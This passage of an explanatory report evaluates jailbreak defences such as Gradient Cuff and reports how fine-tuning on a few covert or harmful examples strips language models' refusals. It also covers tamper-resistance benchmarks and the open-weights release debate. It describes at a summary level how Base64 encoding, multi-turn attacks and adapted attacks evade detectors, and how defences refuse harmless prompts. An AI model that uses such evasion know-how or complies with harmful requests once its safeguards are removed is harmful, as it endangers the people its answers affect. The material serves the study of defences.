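| Rewriting with a tree search | 95.0% | 94.0% | 57.0% | 88.0% |
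| Base64 encoding | 80.2% | 4.0% | 100.0% | 49.0% |
| Translation | 94.6% | 98.0% | 81.1% | 97.5% |
| **Average detection rate** | 88.3% | 76.0% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| **False refusal rate** | 2.2% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 4.0% |

The second step raises the detection rate considerably. Without it, the average was 69.8% on Llama-2 and only 29.6% on Vicuna. Gradient Cuff also did much better on Vicuna than two other defences that require no training. A filter that rejects improbable-looking text detected 40.1%, and SmoothLLM, which has the model answer many randomly altered copies of the prompt, detected 41.3%.

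Gradient Cuff compares less favourably with Llama Guard than the averages suggest. Llama Guard was slightly better on Vicuna overall, and its weak average on Llama-2 comes from Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Without Base64, the two defences are level on Llama-2 (89.9% for Gradient Cuff and 90.4% for Llama Guard), and Llama Guard is well ahead on Vicuna (82.9% to 69.2%). An operator could close the Base64 gap fairly easily by decoding prompts before passing them to Llama Guard.

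Searching for refusal phrases overstates how often attacks succeed, as it did in the Safe LoRA tests on Alpaca. By that measure, attacks on unprotected Vicuna succeeded 76.7% of the time, compared with 46.4% when GPT-4 judged the answers. Gradient Cuff was still effective under the more accurate GPT-4 measure, lowering the success rate from 46.4% to 13.0% on Vicuna and from 16.2% to 2.8% on Llama-2. SmoothLLM did slightly better on Llama-2, at 1.9%.

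### Costs and an adapted attack

Checking a prompt can take up to $N(P+1)$ sampled answers, which is 110 when $N$ and $P$ are both 10. When the team increased the total from 10 answers to 40, adding shifts improved detection by 13.7 percentage points, while adding answers per shift improved it by only 2.6.

Running many of the answers in parallel reduces the delay, but the full check on Llama-2 still took 11.2 times as long as answering without a defence. A prompt rejected at the first step took 2.3 times as long. Harmless prompts nearly always go through both steps, so ordinary users usually face the full delay.

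Gradient Cuff also rejects some harmless requests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-2 scored 37.8% with Gradient Cuff and 41.1% with the filter for improbable text. Vicuna scored 46.2% and 48.7%, respectively. Gradient Cuff lowered scores on this test by rejecting harmless questions, and did not hurt accuracy on the questions it let through. An operator can set a stricter limit on false refusals, but detection fell to 79.7% on Llama-2 and 53.6% on Vicuna when the limit was 1% instead of 5%.

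The team also tested three attacks adapted to the defence. Most results barely changed, but one attack reduced detection on Vicuna, which already refuses unreliably, from 69.4% to 35.6%.

### Independent tests

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 guardrail set-ups against nine attacks, with GPT-4o judging the answers. Gradient Cuff lowered the average attack success rate from 23.7% to 14.8% on Llama-3-8B, the fourth-best result, and from 64.9% to 41.1% on Vicuna-13B, the eighth-best. The best set-up, a separate model that reasons about each prompt before judging it, lowered the rate to 13.5% on Llama-3-8B and 15.6% on Vicuna-13B.

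Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker result on Vicuna to the method's dependence on the protected model's own safety training. This makes sense, since Gradient Cuff can only amplify refusals the model already produces. For the same reason, it is a poor remedy for the damage in the 2023 study. If harmful fine-tuning has removed nearly all of a model's refusals, the loss will stay close to 1 however the embeddings are perturbed, and neither step will reject anything.

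On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, Gradient Cuff also had the highest false refusal rate of any set-up, at 8.3%. The original rates of 2.2% and 3.4% came from only 100 harmless prompts, drawn from the same source as the prompts used to set the threshold. A new kind of harmless prompt can push the rate above the operator's limit.

In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported better protection from Gradient Cuff but greater drawbacks. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered average attack success across six attacks from 9.98% to 2.39%. But it added 39.76 seconds per prompt, when the model alone took 0.86 seconds, and it had a high false refusal rate on several sets of harmless prompts. Their own method, which has a model grade each prompt on a numerical scale, lowered attack success to 0.11% with a delay of 0.77 seconds. SelfGrader competes with Gradient Cuff, but Wang and colleagues,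 who were not proposing a new defence, also found Gradient Cuff's delay among the longest.

The two teams got very different results on one attack, which spreads a harmful request over several conversation turns. Both appear to have used the same 600 prompts and the same model, but Gradient Cuff let 64.8% of the prompts through in the test by Wang and colleagues and 0.33% in the test by Zhang and colleagues. Different thresholds are a likely reason, and a strict threshold would also explain the many false refusals in the later test. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which uses Gradient Cuff as a baseline, sets the threshold to 100, lower than either value in the original experiments. Results for Gradient Cuff are hard to compare unless researchers also report its false refusal rate on the same model.

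Gradient Cuff is also easy to confuse with GradSafe, a detector by a different team. As *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) explains, GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply, computes a gradient for some of the model's weights, and compares its direction with a stored direction typical of unsafe prompts. Gradient Cuff uses only the size of a gradient taken with respect to the prompt's embedding. The distinction matters when reading the 2025 comparison, in which GradSafe lowered attack success on Llama-3-8B only from 23.7% to 22.4%.

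### Chen's other defences and the case for older tools

Hu, Chen and Ho followed Gradient Cuff with Token Highlighter, which changes suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them. It measures how strongly each token pushes the model towards beginning its answer with a fixed, agreeable phrase. The probability of that phrase has an exact gradient, so the method doesn't need to sample dozens of answers. It then shrinks the embeddings of the most influential tokens before the model answers. Chen also co-authored Defensive Prompt Patch, which adds a protective text after the user's prompt. The designers optimize this text against the strongest attacks they can find.

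In his 2025 paper, Chen acknowledges that Gradient Cuff requires a lot of computation and calls Token Highlighter the most efficient of the defences he compared on Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues found less of an advantage for Token Highlighter. In their test, it added 27.78 seconds per prompt and about 29 gigabytes of memory, allowed slightly more successful attacks than Gradient Cuff (3.34%), and refused many harmless prompts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tests combinations of defences because earlier comparisons found no single best one.

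Chen sees these methods as evidence that developers needn't build safeguards for generative AI from scratch. He compares jailbreak prompts to altered images that fool a classifier, and malicious fine-tuning to poisoned training data, and argues that methods for these older machine learning problems "can be easily extended" to the newer ones. Gradient Cuff supports part of this, since a technique for attacking image classifiers became a useful part of a defence for language models. But "easily" is too strong, because an image classifier's mistake is simple to define, whereas Chen notes that deciding whether a prompt or an answer is harmful requires a separate judge, which can be wrong.

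The older research also gives reason to doubt detectors in general. Chen and his co-authors noted in 2017 that one attack on image classifiers had already bypassed ten detection methods, which challenged the assumption that hostile inputs differ measurably from ordinary ones. Gradient Cuff relies on the same assumption for jailbreak prompts, and the adapted attack on Vicuna shows that the assumption can fail for them too.

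## What the findings mean for releasing model weights

How much these findings matter in practice depends on who controls the training. A company that hosts fine-tuning can screen a customer's data, add safety examples to it, test the resulting model and refuse to run it, but a developer who has released a model's weights can do none of this. Chen's two defences are limited in the same way, because Safe LoRA works only if the person fine-tuning the model wants to keep it safe, and Gradient Cuff works only if the person running the model chooses to check the prompts.

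### What a host can check

Data screening did badly in 2023. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* tested three moderation tools on the 100 openly harmful examples from its fine-tuning experiments. OpenAI's public tool flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers, Perspective API flagged 4% and 17%, and Detoxify flagged 6% and 27%. OpenAI's own check on fine-tuning uploads flagged none of the 100, and it also missed the study's other attacks. But the study's GPT-4 judge gave all 100 the highest harmfulness rating, so OpenAI already had a model that could have caught them.

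Better screening can stop openly harmful data, although the host has to inspect its customers' files, which raises privacy and intellectual property concerns. Screening can't do much about the ten covert examples, which no tool flagged, or about Alpaca, which contains little to flag.

A host can also mix safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) into the data a customer uploads, as SafeInstr does. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate when Qi and colleagues tried this method, with the number of added examples in brackets.

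| Fine-tuning data | Original model | No safety examples | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 72.1% (10), 26.4% (50), 23.0% (100) |
| 10 covert examples | 0% | 87.3% | 43.3% (3), 40.0% (5), 13.0% (10) |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 21.8% (250), 19.7% (500), 22.1% (1,000) |

Adding 100 safety examples offset most of the damage from 100 harmful ones, but the model still complied fully with harmful requests almost 13 times as often as the original model. The first 50 safety examples produced most of the improvement. In fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, 1,000 safety examples worked no better than 250. Qi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the training method, since OpenAI's original safety training used human feedback, while the added examples only give the model refusals to copy. They didn't measure whether the safety examples made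 the model worse at the customer's task.

The host can test the fine-tuned model as a last check, but *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that such a test can miss harmful behaviour that appears only under conditions known to the attacker.

Hosts now check more than OpenAI did in 2023. By early 2025, Microsoft was rejecting training files on its Azure service if they contained harmful content above a set severity level. It also tested each finished model for harmful answers before the customer could deploy it. Complaints on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that its checks have tightened too. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reports that OpenAI refused a training file even though its public moderation tool had passed almost all of the data. In 2023, the public tool had been stricter than the checks on training files. In *Fine tuned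 model failing on safety evals*, another customer describes a model for planning data analysis that failed OpenAI's safety tests, although an earlier run on the same data had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that strict checks also block some harmless customers.

OpenAI told developers on May 7, 2026, that it is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to the email quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Microsoft has said that it will continue fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers. Nobody can recall downloaded weights the way a host can shut down a service.

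### The policy argument and its reception

Qi and colleagues argue that hosted fine-tuning makes the risks of closed models more like those of open ones. Policy discussions in 2023 mostly assumed that attackers could not modify the most advanced models. A legislative framework that US Senator Richard Blumenthal promoted that year, for example, relied on licences and testing before release. Such testing gives little assurance about a model that customers later retrain. The researchers suggest that an open model's licence could prescribe a training method or require every fine-tuned version to pass certain safety checks, but they admit that these terms would be hard to enforce against an attacker.

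Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, turned the argument into recommendations for policymakers. Stanford University published the brief in January 2024, but the same seven people, including Chen, wrote both it and the 2023 study, so it is not an outside endorsement. They want companies to tell customers that fine-tuning may weaken a model's safety training and to share tools that would let customers restore it. They also call for legal protection for researchers who test models responsibly. On open release, they advise policymakers to focus more on how people use models than on whether the weights are public.

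The brief overstates the similarity when it says that customers can fine-tune most closed models just like open ones, "resulting in the same risks". The 2023 study claims only that the risks of open and closed models are closer, and its own experiments show why they aren't the same. A host can add safety examples to every customer's data, while an attacker who has the weights will leave them out. The brief also says that closed models may prove easier to protect in future. But it is right about the cost, because with the checks OpenAI had in 2023, removing GPT-3.5's refusals was about as cheap and easy as removing Llama-2's.

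Press coverage in October 2023 largely repeated the findings. Tech Newsday's *Fine-tuning can bypass AI safety guardrails, researchers* (2023) led with the danger from attackers and mentioned the low cost. The New York Times also brought the weakness of safeguards to a wider audience that month with *Researchers Say Guardrails Built Around A.I. Systems Are Not So Sturdy* (2023). Qi and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI before publication. OpenAI's later checks are consistent with their advice, though the company may have had other reasons for them.

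Qi and colleagues thought it unclear whether anyone would be liable, under the law as it stood in 2023, if a developer added safeguards, a customer removed them and the model then caused harm. They noted that the fine-tuning might break the causal link between the original developer and the harm. Their example is a company that fine-tunes a model for a school tutoring app and relies on safety training that no longer works. They argue that the company should invest in safety as seriously as the original developer did.

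The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models cover who has a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act. Someone who modifies a model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on ten examples can remove nearly all of a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that computing power, so computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. A person could fine-tune a model this way without becoming its provider, although other laws might still apply.

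### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A developer who releases weights needs protection that stays in the model whatever users do to it. One early idea was the "self-destructing" model, trained to resist retraining for harmful tasks. Peter Henderson, who worked on both this idea and the 2023 study, describes a first experiment in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023). In a constrained setting, the model still did its intended task well, but retraining it for a harmful task gave an attacker little advantage over starting from random weights.

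Later methods have not held up against determined attackers. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Eight fine-tune the weights, two of them on benign data, and the ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs. For each pairing of model and tampering method, an automated search tried 40 configurations. It selected the most harmful result among those that lost no more than 10% of their score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

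Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method. This result is more meaningful because the search limited how much ability a model could lose. Without that limit, a search can select a broken model, which may comply with a harmful request without giving useful help. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

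Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12. But it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, a drop far too large for most developers to accept.

Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks. Four changed the average harmfulness score under attack by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability and still left the average at 0.70 or more. The seventh, a new version of TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The researchers had called a defence named Triplet a leading method in the paper's February 2026 abstract,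 but in the revised abstract they name no leader and report that the defences largely fail.

Some defences did better against a much weaker attack that used little harmful data and few training steps. A defence called Booster, which the team adjusted for this attack, lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered the Llama-3-8B base model's score only to 0.41. A host is more likely to face this kind of attack because it can screen out most harmful data and limit the amount of training. Methods designed to protect open models may therefore be more useful for hosted ones.

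TamperBench did not cover repairs such as Safe LoRA, because nobody can make the users of an open model apply them. It also left out filtering dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model has less to reveal once it stops refusing. Qi and colleagues expected such filtering to reduce harm but not eliminate it, because a model can generalize from the acceptable material that remains. Thinking Machines Lab, which has released two open-weight models, calls the approach an "active research question" in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Filtering is probably more promising for specialized knowledge, as in biology, than for fraud or propaganda, where ordinary text teaches most of the necessary skills.

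### Lost refusals and added capability

How much harm a model that never refuses can do depends on its abilities. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess how realistic, practical or serious the resulting harm would be, so their results are strong evidence that safety training failed but only weak evidence about how dangerous the models are. Losing refusals matters much more in a model that can find and exploit security flaws on its own.

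Fine-tuning can also make a model better at harmful tasks, and some developers now test for this before they release weights. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described the company's attempt to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The team let the model browse the web while training it on tasks related to creating biological threats, and trained it on hacking challenges in a coding environment. The resulting versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level for biological risk.

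OpenAI assumed attackers could retrain the model, and measured what they might gain by doing so. This is a much better basis for deciding on a release than the original model's refusal rate. But attackers may later find better methods and surpass the developer's best attempt today, and by then the weights are already public.

Before releasing its Inkling models in 2026, Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar fine-tuning study and other internal tests, and four outside organizations also tested the models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. If every developer used this standard, risk could still build up, because each model could be slightly more capable than the last and then be included in the next comparison. The company says staying behind the most dangerous models isn't sufficient, and it also considered whether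 Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters argue that open weights keep control of AI from concentrating in a few companies. Thinking Machines Lab adds that outsiders can inspect and revise the assumptions and biases a developer trained into an open model. Open weights also let outsiders study safety, and neither Safe LoRA nor TamperBench would have been possible without them.

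IBM has a commercial stake in this debate. It publishes its Granite language models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify them, and in December 2023 it launched the AI Alliance with Meta to promote open development. The policy brief that Chen co-wrote is consistent with that position, since it plays down the distinction between open and closed models. But the research behind the brief gives developers good reason not to rely on a model's refusals when judging whether its weights are safe to release.

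The main argument against open release is that it cannot be undone and that misuse keeps getting easier. The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that a new method can strip an open model's safeguards with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the newspaper that this had been very complicated a year earlier and "now you can just do it from your phone". That exaggerates the change, since a short fine-tuning run was already enough to remove Llama-2's safeguards in 2023, but attackers seem to need less skill than before.

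Models' potentially dangerous abilities have also grown. Thinking Machines Lab cites Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and written working attacks without human guidance. If such a model were publicly available, it could help defenders fix flaws or help attackers exploit them first, and Thinking Machines Lab considers the net effect uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones, so developers of open models may not have long to prepare. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that China has embraced open-weight models, so a ban in one country would have limited reach.

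Thinking Machines Lab proposes widening access in stages, such as monitored access and hosted fine-tuning, and moving to the next stage only when the evidence supports it. The 2023 study shows that hosted fine-tuning isn't automatically safe. But mistakes at that stage are easier to correct than after the weights are released, because the host can see what customers upload, tighten its checks and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.
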